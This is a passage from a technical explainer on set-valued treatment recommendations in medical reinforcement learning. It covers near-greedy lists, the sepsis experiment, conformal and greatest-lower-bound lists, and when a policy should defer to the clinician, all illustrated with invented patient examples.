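The only change from the obvious rule is that Q^π replaces Q*, so each action has to qualify on the assumption that later choices will be the worst ones listed. The lists depend on the values and the values depend on the lists, so the algorithm improves both step by step:

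1. Estimate V* with ordinary Q-learning, and set all the new values Q(s, a) to zero.
2. Take a transition from the records: a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′.
3. Make a temporary list for s′ of all actions whose current value is at least (1 − ζ) · V*(s′).
4. Compute a target. If the list has any actions on it, the target is r plus γ times the lowest value on the list. If it is empty, use the highest value of any action in s′ instead.
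5. Move Q(s, a) part of the way towards the target, and repeat with another transition.

Early in training, all values are near zero and the lists are empty, so the algorithm behaves like ordinary Q-learning. As the values rise, actions pass the threshold and the targets switch to the worst case. In the two-step example, both second treatments stay on their lists, so giving a vasopressor first has a worst-case value of 0.74. This is below 0.76, so only fluids remain at the first decision. The method settles later lists first and leaves earlier decisions with whatever margin remains, which is a drawback if patients have strong preferences about the first decision.

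A simpler rule, which Tang and colleagues call conservative, assumes that the future always uses up the whole margin. It lists an action if

r(s, a) + γ · (1 − ζ) · E[V*(s′)] ≥ (1 − ζ) · V*(s)

If the only reward comes at the end of the stay, as with a reward for survival, r is zero at every earlier step. The factor (1 − ζ) then cancels, and only actions exactly as good as the best qualify. The conservative rule is safe, but in this case it offers almost no choice before the last decision.

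The near-greedy rule has a guarantee for processes in which a patient can never return to an earlier state, provided no reward is negative. The proof works backwards from the end. Suppose every later list keeps at least (1 − ζ) of the achievable value. Then the best action in the current state satisfies

Q^π(s, a*) = r + γ · E[V^π(s′)] ≥ r + γ · (1 − ζ) · E[V*(s′)] ≥ (1 − ζ) · V*(s)

so it always qualifies, and no list is empty. Any other listed action has passed the same threshold, so the current list also keeps (1 − ζ) of the value. Repeating this for each earlier state gives exactly one solution, and the algorithm converges to it under the usual conditions for this kind of learning.

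If patients can return to earlier states, there may be no solution. Tang and colleagues give an example with two states in a row, where the second leads to a reward of 1, the discount factor is 0.9 and the margin is 20%. Going back from the second state to the first and then forward again delays the reward by two steps, which lowers its value to 0.81. This is above the threshold of 0.8, so "back" belongs on the list. But once it is listed, the worst case is a user who always goes back and never reaches the reward. The value of "back" then drops to zero, and it no longer belongs on the list. A learning algorithm can keep adding and removing such an action forever.

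In simulations with loops, the lists kept changing when the discount factor was close to 1 or the margin was large. In one chain of five states with a discount factor of 0.9, they settled for margins up to 10% but not for 20%. The lists are less likely to settle when the discount factor is near 1 because the worst case then extends over many more steps. Medical applications usually need a discount factor near 1, since a death in ten days matters about as much as a death tomorrow.

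### The sepsis experiment of 2020

Tang and colleagues applied the method to 20,940 patients with sepsis from MIMIC-III, of whom 2,883 died in hospital. They used the same setup as the AI Clinician, with four-hour steps, 750 states, 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, and a reward of 100 for survival and −100 for death, but changed the fluid dose ranges on a critical-care doctor's advice. In each state, they allowed only actions that clinicians had taken at least five times.

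This setting meets neither condition of the guarantee, because patients can return to the same state and the reward for death is negative. The discount factor was 0.99. To help the values converge, the team gradually reduced the learning rate during training and used ordinary Q-learning targets where V* was negative.

They suggest adding the time to the state, so that no patient can be in the same state twice. With 18 steps in the 72-hour window, this would turn 750 states into 13,500. The training set had about 14,700 patients with roughly 14 steps each, so an average state would contain about 15 decisions, spread over up to 25 actions. Adding the time would therefore provide the guarantee but make the values far less reliable.

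With a margin of 5%, half of the states had more than one action on their list. The lists often grouped similar amounts of fluid, or similar doses of a vasopressor given with a little fluid, as a doctor would expect of near-equivalent treatments.

On the test patients, the observed value of clinicians' treatment was 73.1. The team estimated values of 91.6 for the single-action policy and 84.3 for the lists. They used a doubly robust estimator, which combines reweighted records with predicted values so that one can compensate for errors in the other. Ignoring the slight discounting, these values correspond to survival of about 87% under clinicians' treatment, 96% under the single-action policy and 92% under the lists. The lists therefore looked better than usual care, but their estimated death rate was nearly twice that of the single-action policy.

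The estimated loss in value from offering a choice was 8%, above the 5% margin. Always taking the worst listed action could lose more, because the evaluation spread 99% of the probability over all the listed actions. A weighted version of the estimator gave 92.2 and 89.7, a loss of under 3%, so whether the lists stayed within the margin depends on which of these two standard estimators is used. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) warns that such estimates also depend on how the designers define the states, actions and rewards. Tang and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether the lists were reasonable, and the scores are too uncertain to show that either policy would save lives.

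Healthier states had longer lists than sicker ones. Tang and colleagues suggest that the choice of treatment matters less when a patient is stable, and Nanayakkara and colleagues also found closer action values in healthier patients. But a proportional margin would produce some of this difference by itself. In a state with a value of 90 (95% survival), it allows a loss of 2.25 percentage points of survival, while in a state with a value of 20 (60% survival), it allows 0.5. Repeating the count with a fixed margin would show how much of the difference remains.

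Strangely, the lists often presented very high doses of both drugs as equivalent to no treatment. Tang and colleagues suggest that patients who receive such doses may be so ill that the outcome is the same either way. This explanation fits poorly with their own rule. Where death is more likely than survival even under the best policy, V* is negative and no second action can pass the threshold, so the pairs should come from states in which the model predicted that most patients would survive.

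Confounding by severity seems more likely. Suppose that in one state, doctors give high doses only to the sicker patients, raising their survival rate from 0.60 to 0.75, while the healthier patients survive at a rate of 0.75 without treatment. The two options then look equally good. A doctor who relied on the list and withheld treatment from one of the sicker patients would lower that patient's chance of survival by 15 percentage points.

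The reward may also have contributed. Tang and colleagues rewarded only the final outcome, which may have made doing nothing look better than it would have under another reward. In *Deep Normed Embeddings for Patient Representation* (2022), a sepsis policy rewarded the same way recommended no treatment in about 53% of states. The share fell to 18% and 29% with two versions of a reward that also counted changes along the way. Comparing the recorded severity and survival of the patients behind each pair would help decide between these explanations, although it would miss unrecorded differences.

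### Several outcomes instead of one

These lists include treatments with slightly lower survival so that doctors can consider factors the reward leaves out. *Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes for Data-Driven Decision Support* (Lizotte and Laber, 2016) instead estimates several outcomes separately and removes a treatment only if another is clearly better. For each outcome, clinicians choose a difference Δ that is too small to matter. One treatment *practically dominates* another if it is better by more than Δ on at least one outcome and not worse by more than Δ on any.

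Suppose again that fluid collects on the lungs in 5% of patients like A who receive fluids and in 1% of those who receive a vasopressor, and that differences of up to two percentage points don't matter for either outcome. Fluids are one point better on survival, too little to matter, and four points worse on the complication. The vasopressor therefore dominates, which breaks the tie without anyone having to judge how bad the complication is compared with death.

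This definition has a flaw when there are three or more treatments. Lizotte and Laber give an example with scores of (4.9, 4.9), (3.0, 5.2) and (1.8, 5.6) on two outcomes and a Δ of 0.5. The first treatment dominates the second, and the second dominates the third, but the first does not dominate the third, which is 0.7 better on the second outcome. If only the first and third are available, both stay on the list. Adding the second removes the third, even though the second is not worth offering. They therefore use a stricter test, in which a treatment that is even slightly better on one outcome stays on the list, with a warning if it is much worse on another. Patient A's doctor would see both options and a warning about fluids.

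Lizotte and Laber tested this method on a trial of 1,460 patients with schizophrenia, who started on one of five drugs and could later switch. The outcomes were symptoms and body weight. With a Δ of 2.5 percentile points, and after removing the drugs with warnings, the lists for the first decision included an average of 4.3 of the five drugs. Such lists exclude so few drugs that they give a doctor little guidance, though Lizotte and Laber regard more choice as an advantage. When they kept only drugs that remained good whichever listed treatment came later, the average fell to 2.6. In the worst case, the method's computing time grows exponentially with the number of decisions, so it suits two-stage treatment better than hourly decisions about blood pressure.

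### How people choose from a list

The worst-case value assumes that users choose as badly as the list allows. Milani Fard and Pineau tested lists with people in a web game. Players clicked on words in Wikipedia pages to reach as many pages as possible containing a target word, and some players saw highlighted words from a set-valued policy with a 10% margin. For the target "marriage", players reached 1.94 pages on their own and 2.63 with the highlights, while the computer alone reached 1.88. The improvement was statistically significant for three of the four targets that the paper reports. For the fourth, the computer alone did much worse than people, and the highlights made little difference.

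*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test, in which about 1,600 people played a game about containing a wildfire. An AI agent scored the possible actions, and players could choose only those whose scaled score was within a margin ε of the best, after the other actions' scores were given a small random boost. Players with these lists did about 30% better than players without them and over 2% better than the AI agent alone. The method has no worst-case guarantee, and the team chooses ε by trying different values on players and keeping the one with the best results. A hospital can't experiment on patients in this way, and it could hardly forbid a doctor to use a treatment that is missing from the list.

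In both games, people with a list outperformed the computer, so they were not choosing the worst options. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues, who study single decisions, value a list by how a clinician might choose from it. One version assumes that clinicians are equally likely to choose any listed treatment, and another assumes that they choose in the same proportions as in the past. With equal probabilities, the four combinations in the two-step example would average 0.77, and the lists that failed the worst-case test would pass.

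The average value can be too optimistic, however, because a doctor who always prefers the less invasive treatment may pick the worse option every time, for a good reason unrelated to survival. Only the worst-case value accounts for such a doctor. Reporting both values would show a hospital how much outcomes depend on its doctors' habits.

### What the three patients are offered

Suppose that the invented survival probabilities for A, B and C already assume the worst listed choices later on. A 5% margin then gives these lists:

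| Patient (all numbers invented) | Best value | Lowest acceptable value | Listed treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, a tie | 0.82 | 0.779 | Fluids, vasopressor |
| B, thin data | 0.66 | 0.627 | Fluids |
| C, clear | 0.70 | 0.665 | Vasopressor |

The list suits patient A, whose doctor can choose from it based on the state of the patient's lungs or kidneys. The single recommendation for patient C is also reasonable, as long as hidden confounding has not inflated the treatment's estimated benefit.

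The result is misleading for B. The vasopressor's value is 0.007 below the threshold, and one more survivor among the roughly 19 patients used to estimate it would have put the vasopressor on the list. So would a fixed margin of five points. B's doctor sees only one treatment, as C's doctor does, and isn't shown how close the vasopressor came to being listed.

Widening the margin to 10% doesn't help, because the lists for A and B then both contain fluids, a vasopressor and the combination of the two, which makes B look like a tie. Like the action gap, the margin doesn't account for how precise the estimates are. Milani Fard and Pineau left this kind of uncertainty to future work, and Lizotte and Laber named it as a next step. A list based on statistical confidence would keep the vasopressor for B, because the data have not ruled out that it is the best treatment.

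## Offering every treatment that the data cannot rule out

A policy can keep the vasopressor on patient B's list only if it accounts for how precise its estimates are. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues propose two ways to build lists that reflect this uncertainty, for decisions that doctors make once per patient, such as whether to give a massive blood transfusion.

They describe their work as the first to use set-valued policies for this purpose, but earlier work had already produced lists of treatments for single decisions. In *Near-optimal Individualized Treatment Recommendations*, Meng, Zhao and colleagues (2020) listed every treatment whose expected outcome was within a chosen ratio of the best. They argued that noise can change the ranking of the top treatments, and that it is wrong to withhold the alternatives from patients. With death rates as the outcome and a ratio of 1.2, their rule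 would list two treatments for invented patient A, three for B and one for C. These lists are sensible, but only by coincidence, because the rule ignores the intervals.

### The greatest-lower-bound rule

For a single decision, the action value is the average outcome μ(s, a) that patients in state s would have with treatment a. Let ℓ(s, a) and u(s, a) be the lower and upper ends of its interval. The greatest-lower-bound rule takes the highest lower end as a benchmark and keeps every treatment whose upper end reaches it:

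C(s) = all treatments a with u(s, a) ≥ max ℓ(s, a′) over all treatments a′

| Patient (all numbers invented) | Benchmark | Greatest-lower-bound list | List with a 5% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, a tie | 0.80 (fluids) | Fluids, vasopressor | Fluids, vasopressor |
| B, thin data | 0.60 (fluids) | Fluids, vasopressor, both together | Fluids |
| C, clear | 0.67 (vasopressor) | Vasopressor | Vasopressor |

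For B, the interval reaches 0.84 for a vasopressor and 0.72 for the combination, so both stay on the list. The rule drops only the option of doing nothing, whose interval ends at 0.52. The 5% margin had kept only fluids.

The list may be long because several treatments are equally good or because the records contain little information about any of them, so the doctor should see the intervals next to the list.

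The rule can also drop a treatment that is nearly as good as the best. If the hospital had data on 16 times as many patients like A and the estimates stayed the same, the intervals would shrink to a quarter of their width. The interval for fluids would then start at 0.815, where the vasopressor's ends. With slightly more data, the rule would drop the vasopressor over a one-point difference that many doctors would consider unimportant. A hospital can prevent this by lowering the benchmark by a margin, but a margin of five points would also put the combination on C's list, because the combination's interval reaches 0.64 and the benchmark would fall to 0.62.

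### When the list is sure to contain a best treatment

The rule guarantees a minimum probability, called coverage, that the list contains at least one best treatment. Let a* be a truly best treatment and b the one that sets the benchmark. The rule drops a* only if u(s, a*) is below ℓ(s, b). Since a* is at least as good as b, this can happen only if the upper end for a* is below its true value or the lower end for b is above its true value. With 95% intervals, each error has a probability of 2.5%, so the list contains a best treatment at least 95% of the time.

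The proof assumes that b was chosen in advance, but the rule picks b because the lower end of its interval is high, which favours treatments whose benefit is overestimated. With four equally good treatments and independent errors, the chance that at least one lower end is above the true value is about 10%. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues therefore suggest choosing b on a separate part of the data.

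Zheng and Jin (2026), in *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions*, study the same difficulty for sets of likely outcomes. Suppose an analyst builds one set for each of four treatments, and each set contains the true outcome for 90% of patients. If the doctor picks the treatment whose worst likely outcome is best, that choice favours sets that are too optimistic. At worst, each set fails for a different tenth of the patients and the doctor picks the failing set whenever there is one, so the chosen set contains the true outcome for only 60% of patients. Zheng and Jin instead require coverage for the treatment that the doctor's rule selects. They tested their method in simulations and on an email-marketing experiment.

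The way the greatest-lower-bound rule compares intervals offsets much of this problem. Suppose two treatments have estimated survival probabilities of 0.70 and 0.64, each with an interval of ±0.035. The intervals overlap, so the second treatment stays on the list, although the difference would be significant in an ordinary test (p = 0.02). For two equally precise and independent estimates, the chance of dropping the truly better treatment is at most about 0.3%. With few treatments, the list is more likely to be too long than to miss the best option.

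The guarantee depends more on whether the intervals are right. Analysts can compute them for linear models, if the model has the correct form, and for random forests, which average many decision trees. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues say that few other established methods exist, and they also assume overlap and no hidden confounding. An analyst worried about hidden confounding can apply the rule to intervals widened to allow for it. In the earlier calculation for patient C, a hidden factor with Γ = 1.5 widened the range for a vasopressor to 0.625–0.75 and the range for the combination to about 0.51–0.675. With these ranges, the combination would join C's list.

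### The conformal version

The second method needs no intervals. It uses conformal prediction, which sets a cut-off from held-out data so that a list misses the right answer only at a chosen rate, here 10%. The steps are:

1. Divide the records into three parts. In their simulations, Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues used 40%, 40% and 20%.
2. Train any treatment policy on the first part. Use it to name an estimated best treatment for each patient in the third part.
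3. Train a model of outcomes on the second part, and use its predictions μ̂ to score every treatment: score(s, a) = max μ̂(s, a′) − μ̂(s, a), where the maximum covers all treatments other than a.
4. Find the score of the estimated best treatment for each patient in the third part. Set the cut-off so that about 90% of these scores are at or below it.
5. For a new patient, list every treatment whose score is at or below the cut-off.

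For patient A, fluids score −0.01, a vasopressor 0.01, the combination 0.08 and doing nothing 0.12. For patient B, fluids score −0.04, a vasopressor 0.04, the combination 0.06 and doing nothing 0.21. With a cut-off of 0.05, the list would contain fluids and a vasopressor for both patients, and only a vasopressor for patient C. With a cut-off of 0.03, B's list would contain only fluids.

The score of every treatment except the leader is its distance from the leader. If the cut-off is positive, the method therefore lists all treatments within a fixed margin of the leader, which comes from the data instead of from clinicians. The width of B's interval for a vasopressor has no effect on the list. The cut-off reflects how far the policy and the outcome model disagree across all patients, so the method adapts to the dataset much more than to the individual patient.

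Too much agreement between the policy and the outcome model can instead leave the list empty. If the policy always recommends the treatment that the outcome model ranks highest, no score is above zero and the cut-off can be negative. With a cut-off of −0.02, patient A would get an empty list, because even the score for fluids, −0.01, is above the cut-off. In their evaluation, Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues treat an empty list as leaving the whole choice to the doctor.

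### Why the method adds random labels

Ordinary conformal prediction uses held-out data that contain the right answers. Here, each patient's true best treatment is unknown because nobody saw what the other treatments would have done, so an estimate is used instead. If the estimated best treatments fit the outcome model better than the true ones would, the cut-off is too low.

To correct for this, Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues replace each patient's estimated best treatment in the third part with a random one with probability r. With four treatments and r = 0.1, about 7.5% of the labels change, since a random draw sometimes repeats the original. The changed labels mostly have high scores, so they take up three quarters of the 10% that may exceed the cut-off. The cut-off then has to cover about 97% of the unchanged labels instead of 90%, which makes the lists longer.

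This guarantees coverage if random treatments tend to score higher than both the estimated and the true best treatments, and if r is above a certain threshold. The first condition is plausible when the outcome model is reasonably good, but an analyst cannot calculate the threshold because it depends on the true best treatments. Coverage is also guaranteed without random labels if the outcome model ranks the treatments correctly for every patient, but then its top-ranked treatment is already a best one and no list is needed to find it.

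Even when it holds, the conformal guarantee is weaker than the greatest-lower-bound rule's because it is *marginal*, an average over all patients. A method could list a best treatment for only 45% of the rarest tenth of patients and 95% of the rest, and still average 90%. Patient B could easily be in that tenth. The greatest-lower-bound guarantee is *conditional*, meaning it applies to each kind of patient separately.

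### Scoring a list when someone else chooses

Coverage is a poor score for comparing methods because a list of every available treatment always contains a best one. In one simulation with four treatments, Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues built conformal lists from a poor linear policy that covered a best treatment in every case but contained 3.45 treatments on average. Coverage also doesn't measure whether a method finds ties, because a list only has to include one of two equally good treatments.

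They therefore also score the outcomes that patients would have after a doctor chooses from the list. The *set-policy value* is

V(C) = E[ Σ p(a | C(s), s) · μ(s, a) ]

where the sum covers the treatments on the list, E averages over patients and p is the choice function, the probability that the doctor picks treatment a. The real choice function is unknown until doctors use the lists, so the team uses the uniform choice and the choice based on past habits as stand-ins. The formula for past habits is

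p(a | C(s), s) = e(a | s) / Σ e(a′ | s)

where e(a | s) is the behaviour policy's probability of treatment a and the sum again covers the listed treatments.

By the earlier calculations, B's intervals correspond to about 240 similar patients on fluids, 60 on the combination, 19 on a vasopressor and 190 on no treatment. A uniform choice from B's list of three gives a value of 0.627. If doctors followed past habits, they would pick fluids 75% of the time and the value would be 0.646. Neither value could exceed the 0.66 for fluids alone, because an average of several estimates cannot exceed the highest of them. The set-policy value can therefore show how much a hospital might lose by offering a choice, but not what it gains when a doctor notices something that the records lack, because neither the uniform choice nor past habits use such information.

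If doctors choose at least as well as chance, the value estimated under a uniform choice is a lower limit on the real value. The value estimated from past habits is accurate if doctors keep choosing in the same proportions, but seeing a vasopressor listed next to fluids may well change their choices.

To estimate the value under past habits from records, Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues use a doubly robust estimator:

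V̂(C) = average over patients of [ m(s) + 1(A in C(s)) / g(s) · (Y − m(s)) ]

A is the treatment the patient received, Y is the outcome, and 1(A in C(s)) is 1 if that treatment is on the list C(s) and 0 otherwise. The quantity g(s) is the probability that doctors chose a listed treatment, and m(s) is the predicted outcome when they did. In simulations, the estimate stayed accurate when the team gave incomplete information to one of the two models used to estimate g(s) and m(s).

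This estimate is more stable than one for a single rare treatment. Of the 509 patients like B, 319 received a listed treatment, so each of those 319 counts about 1.6 times. If the policy always gave patients like B a vasopressor, the evaluation would count each of the 19 who received one about 27 times, and one unusual death could change the result.

### Finding simulated ties

In the first simulation, Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues trained on 10,000 patients with five recorded features and tested on 5,000. Treatments 1 and 2 were equally good for about 64% of patients, treatment 3 was best for the rest, and treatment 4 was never best. The causal forest in the table is a random forest that estimates treatment effects.

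| Method | Found the two-way tie exactly | Found the single best treatment exactly | Average list length | Coverage | Value, uniform choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal forest, one treatment | 0% | 99% | 1.00 | 96% | 2.29 |
| Conformal lists from the causal forest, r = 0 | 70% | 99% | 1.49 | 97% | 2.28 |
| Conformal lists from the causal forest, r = 0.1 | 84% | 97% | 1.63 | 98% | 2.28 |
| Greatest lower bound, linear model | 81% | 100% | 1.62 | 97% | 2.27 |
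| Greatest lower bound, random forest | 31% | 18% | 2.64 | 100% | 1.51 |
| Conformal lists from the poor linear policy | 0% | 29% | 3.45 | 100% | 1.24 |

The single-treatment policies could never recover the tie because they can name only one treatment. Among the list methods, the best found the tie in 81–84% of cases and lost almost no value. The same greatest-lower-bound rule found it in only 31% of cases when used with the random forest's wider intervals. Perfect lists would have averaged about 1.64 treatments, close to the average lengths for the two best methods.

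The task was much easier than a clinical one. The best treatments improved the outcome by two or three points, while chance variation between patients with the same features had a standard deviation of 0.1. In survival data, a difference of five percentage points must be detected against a standard deviation of more than 40 points. Every treatment also had at least a 17% chance of being chosen in every state, so the simulation contained no patients like B.

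A second simulation divided the patients into four groups, two with a tie for the best treatment and two with a single best treatment. The greatest-lower-bound rule did worse here. With the linear model, it found the ties in 61% and 63% of cases but the single best treatments in only 11% and 6%, probably because the model could not represent the more complicated pattern. Choosing uniformly at random from its lists gave a value of 1.91, against 2.52 for the causal forest's single recommendations. Conformal lists from the causal forest, with r = 0.15, matched the true set in 92–95% of cases in every group.

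With r = 0, however, the same conformal method found the ties in only 42% and 37% of cases. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues suggest choosing the r with the highest set-policy value. In this simulation, that would have meant choosing r = 0 over r = 0.15, even though it found fewer ties, because its value was 2.51 rather than 2.49. Choosing by value favours short lists, because adding a worse treatment by mistake lowers the value and adding an equally good one leaves it unchanged. It is safer to show doctors the lists for several values of r, as the team did with its fertility data.

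### Fertility treatment and trauma care

The fertility data covered 18,538 cycles of in-vitro fertilisation (IVF). Before egg collection, doctors give hormones called gonadotropins to make several follicles, the sacs in which eggs mature, grow at once. The policy chose among six dose levels to maximise the number of follicles. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues compared the lists of doses for r = 0.6, 0.3 and 0. As r fell, the high doses left the lists first and the middle doses remained. Most patients' lists still included several doses.

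The shift towards lower doses is useful because high doses can cause ovarian hyperstimulation syndrome, a potentially dangerous overreaction of the ovaries. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues compared always choosing the lowest listed dose with choosing at random. Always choosing the lowest reduced the estimated level of estradiol, a hormone that indicates the risk of the syndrome, and produced only slightly fewer follicles. They note that the pattern agrees with recent clinical evidence. But doctors often give high doses to women whom they expect to respond poorly. If the records omit some of the reasons for that expectation, high doses will look less effective than they are and will be left off the lists too readily.

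The trauma data had 32,480 training records of accident victims, and the only choice was whether to give a massive transfusion. With two options, listing both is the same as making no recommendation. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) studies this case on its own. The team selected the greatest-lower-bound rule with a linear model as the best candidate, and it left the decision to the doctor for 15% of the 6,679 test patients.

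All the methods had estimated values close to that of the doctors' own decisions. These estimates give no evidence that the lists would save lives, and little reason to prefer the selected method to the others. The test records contained neither treatments nor outcomes, so nobody could check whether the 15% were the patients for whom the choice was really uncertain.

### From one decision to a sequence

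Valid intervals are harder to obtain for patients who receive several treatments in a row. *Dynamic treatment regimes* (Laber, Lizotte and colleagues, 2010) explains the problem for two treatment steps. The analyst estimates the value of each second treatment, takes the higher estimate for each patient, and uses it to estimate the value of the first treatment. The errors in this estimate follow the usual normal curve if one second treatment is far better than the other, but not if the two are equal, because the higher estimate then has the upward bias described earlier.

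The usual interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate can therefore miss the true value too often, as *A tutorial on optimal dynamic treatment regimes* (2025) also warns. *On Prediction and Tolerance Intervals for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2017) notes that this happens when two or more treatments lead to nearly the same outcome. Doctors most need a list in these cases. An inflated later value can also raise the lower bound of one first treatment and push a good alternative off the list. Shrinking the estimates to remove the bias is risky. Laber and colleagues show that too much shrinkage can make the estimates arbitrarily bad, and they propose an adaptive confidence interval designed to remain reliable near ties.

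They applied it to a trial in children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Each child started at random on a low dose of the stimulant methylphenidate or on low-intensity behavioural therapy. Children who did not respond were randomised again, either to more of the same treatment or to both treatments together. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports the results for 138 children, 81 of whom were randomised a second time. Every 90% interval for the difference between the first treatments included zero. At the second step, the intervals excluded zero only for children who had adhered poorly to their first treatment. A list built from these intervals would include both starting treatments for every child, and would narrow to a single follow-up treatment only for those with poor adherence. With so few children, the failure to separate the starting treatments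 is as likely to come from a lack of data as from the treatments being equally good.

Another approach is to list whole treatment plans. *Identifying a set that contains the best dynamic treatment regimes* (Ertefaie, Wu and colleagues, 2015) does this for trials that randomise patients more than once. *Adjusting for Partial Compliance in SMARTs* (2020) uses the same idea, comparing each plan with the best one and keeping those that the data cannot distinguish from it. The ADHD trial contains four such plans, two starting treatments with two follow-ups each, so this takes three comparisons instead of the six needed to compare every pair. Listing whole plans also keeps small losses from adding up, as long as the doctor follows one plan to the end. But the number of plans grows too quickly for intensive care. With 25 actions at each of 14 steps, there are too many to compare, even if each plan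 ignored how the patient responded.

Marrero (2022), in *Simulation-Based Sets of Similar-Performing Actions in Finite Markov Decision Process Models*, makes a list of treatments for each yearly decision over ten years. The method simulates patients with high blood pressure and compares the treatment a guideline recommends with each alternative. An alternative stays on the list if its value is not statistically different from that of the guideline's treatment. This rule removes significantly better treatments as well as worse ones, though a doctor would presumably want to see the better ones.

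The intervals in this method measure only the noise of the simulation. Simulating more patients narrows the intervals without adding information about real patients, and with enough simulated patients even a trivial difference in value removes a treatment from the list. Each value also assumes that doctors follow the guideline at every later step, so the lists don't account for doctors who depart from it year after year.

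For a decision in intensive care, an analyst can avoid part of the problem by estimating the value of giving each treatment now and usual care afterwards, rather than the best later treatments. The calculation then has no maximum over later options, so ordinary intervals work again if there are enough patients on each treatment. Applying the greatest-lower-bound rule to these values gives a list of the treatments that could be best for patient B now, given what the hospital's doctors normally do next. If such lists change how doctors treat patients later, the analyst has to recalculate the values.

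## Deciding when to defer to the clinician

Deferring an ambiguous case to a doctor helps only if the doctor would do better than the policy, and by enough to justify the doctor's time. An ambiguity score describes only the policy, so it can't show whether the doctor would do better.

### Comparing the policy with the clinician

Let V_policy(s) be the expected outcome for patients in state s if doctors follow the recommendation, V_clinician(s) the expected outcome if they decide without one, and c the cost of a deferral in the same units. Deferral is worthwhile if

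V_clinician(s) − c > V_policy(s)

Suppose survival is the outcome and c is 0.01, which accounts for the delay and the time taken from other patients. Deferring is then worthwhile only if 100 deferrals save more than one life. The table shows this calculation for the three patients, using invented results for today's doctors.

| Patient (all numbers invented) | Policy | Clinician | Clinician minus cost | Response |
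|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a tie | 0.82 | 0.815 | 0.805 | Show both options |
| B, thin data | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.68 | Defer |
| C, clear | 0.70 | 0.652 | 0.642 | Recommend a vasopressor |

For patients like A, the doctors choose fluids half the time and a vasopressor half the time, so their survival rate is the average of 0.82 and 0.81. This differs from the policy's rate by half a percentage point, and a longer assessment could hardly improve on either. Showing both options takes no more of the doctor's time than showing one, and it lets the doctor consider the patient's lungs and kidneys when choosing.

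B's doctor can scan the heart at the bedside, but the records don't contain the result. Suppose one in five patients like B has a weak heart, and these patients survive with probability 0.50 on fluids and 0.65 on a vasopressor. The others survive with probability 0.70 on fluids. Giving everyone fluids yields an average survival probability of 0.66, but a doctor who chooses by the scan achieves 0.2 × 0.65 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.69.

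For C, the doctors give a vasopressor to 50% of patients, both treatments to 40% and fluids to 10%. The policy gains nearly five points by always recommending a vasopressor, so the doctors' disagreement here is a reason to recommend a treatment rather than defer.

That conclusion depends on the 0.70 being accurate. A hospital can observe the doctors' 0.652 by counting survivors, but the 0.70 is an estimate of what would happen if every patient like C received a vasopressor. Suppose doctors give it to the stronger half, who survive at a rate of 0.70, and the weaker half would survive at a rate of only 0.50 if they received it. The true value is then 0.60, and following the recommendation would lead to about five more deaths per 100 patients than the doctors' current choices, but no ambiguity score would reveal the error.

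Whether to defer for patient B depends on which clinician takes over. In the records, 190 of about 509 similar patients received no treatment. At the survival rates in the first table, clinicians' past choices give an average survival of 0.57, compared with 0.66 for the policy. A system that judged doctors by past practice would therefore recommend fluids for B, while one that accounted for the scan would defer. Most published methods judge doctors by past practice because the records contain nothing else to judge them by.

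### Withholding a recommendation when the interval includes zero

The simplest rule ignores the clinician's results altogether. For two treatments a and a′, with ℓ and u the lower and upper ends of the range for each one's expected outcome, the system

recommends a if ℓ(s, a) > u(s, a′), recommends a′ if ℓ(s, a′) > u(s, a), and otherwise defers.

The rule recommends a treatment only if its worst plausible result is better than the other's best plausible result, so that the range for the difference between them excludes zero. Jesson et al. and Oprescu et al. used this rule in their tests on premature babies. With two treatments, it gives the same answers as the greatest-lower-bound list, which left the decision to the doctor for 15% of trauma patients.

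Gutman and colleagues make deferral a standard output of their framework for treatment recommendations. They argue that a system doesn't need an accurate estimate for every patient, as long as the recommendations it gives improve average outcomes over current practice. Stricter settings for statistical and causal uncertainty widen the estimated ranges and lead to more deferrals.

The rule recommends a vasopressor for C and defers for A and B. If the ranges also allow for a hidden factor with Γ = 1.5, they overlap for C's two leading options. The rule then defers to the doctor for all three patients, although the doctor is expected to do better only for B.

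Ghoummaid and Shalit (2024), in *When to Act and When to Ask*, criticise the rule for not learning where the expert is strong or weak. They compare it with a pessimistic rule that never defers and chooses the treatment with the higher lower bound. The pessimistic rule gives B fluids, because 0.60 is above 0.40. It is suitable when no competent doctor is available, but it always favours the familiar treatment when data on the other are scarce.

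*A Causal Target for Learning to Defer Under Hidden Confounding* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more gradual rule. Its model learns a higher probability of deferral the more the outcome ranges of the two treatments overlap. This avoids an abrupt change when two ranges just touch, but overlap is a poor guide to how much a doctor could add. Measured as the length that two ranges share divided by the total length they cover, the overlap between fluids and a vasopressor is 60% for A but only 27% for B, because B's range for a vasopressor is so wide. The model would therefore defer more often for A, where the treatments are tied, than for B, whose doctor has useful information.

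### Deferral as one more action

Boominathan, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes*, take the doctor's performance into account by adding "defer" to the list of treatments. Its reward is

r(defer) = r(a) + λ

where a is the treatment the doctor chose and λ is a small bonus. A model trained on these rewards learns to defer where doctors usually choose well and to recommend a treatment where they often choose badly.

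They applied this to women with uncomplicated urinary tract infections at two Boston hospitals. Doctors have to prescribe an antibiotic days before the laboratory results arrive. They chose among two first-line and two second-line drugs. Second-line drugs work more often, but using them widely breeds resistant bacteria. The laboratory later tests each sample against all four drugs, which shows whether the ones the doctor rejected would have worked. No such test exists for low blood pressure, so the outcome of the treatment not given stays unknown.

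The reward combines the two aims:

r(a) = ω · (1 if the drug works) + (1 − ω) · (1 if it is a first-line drug)

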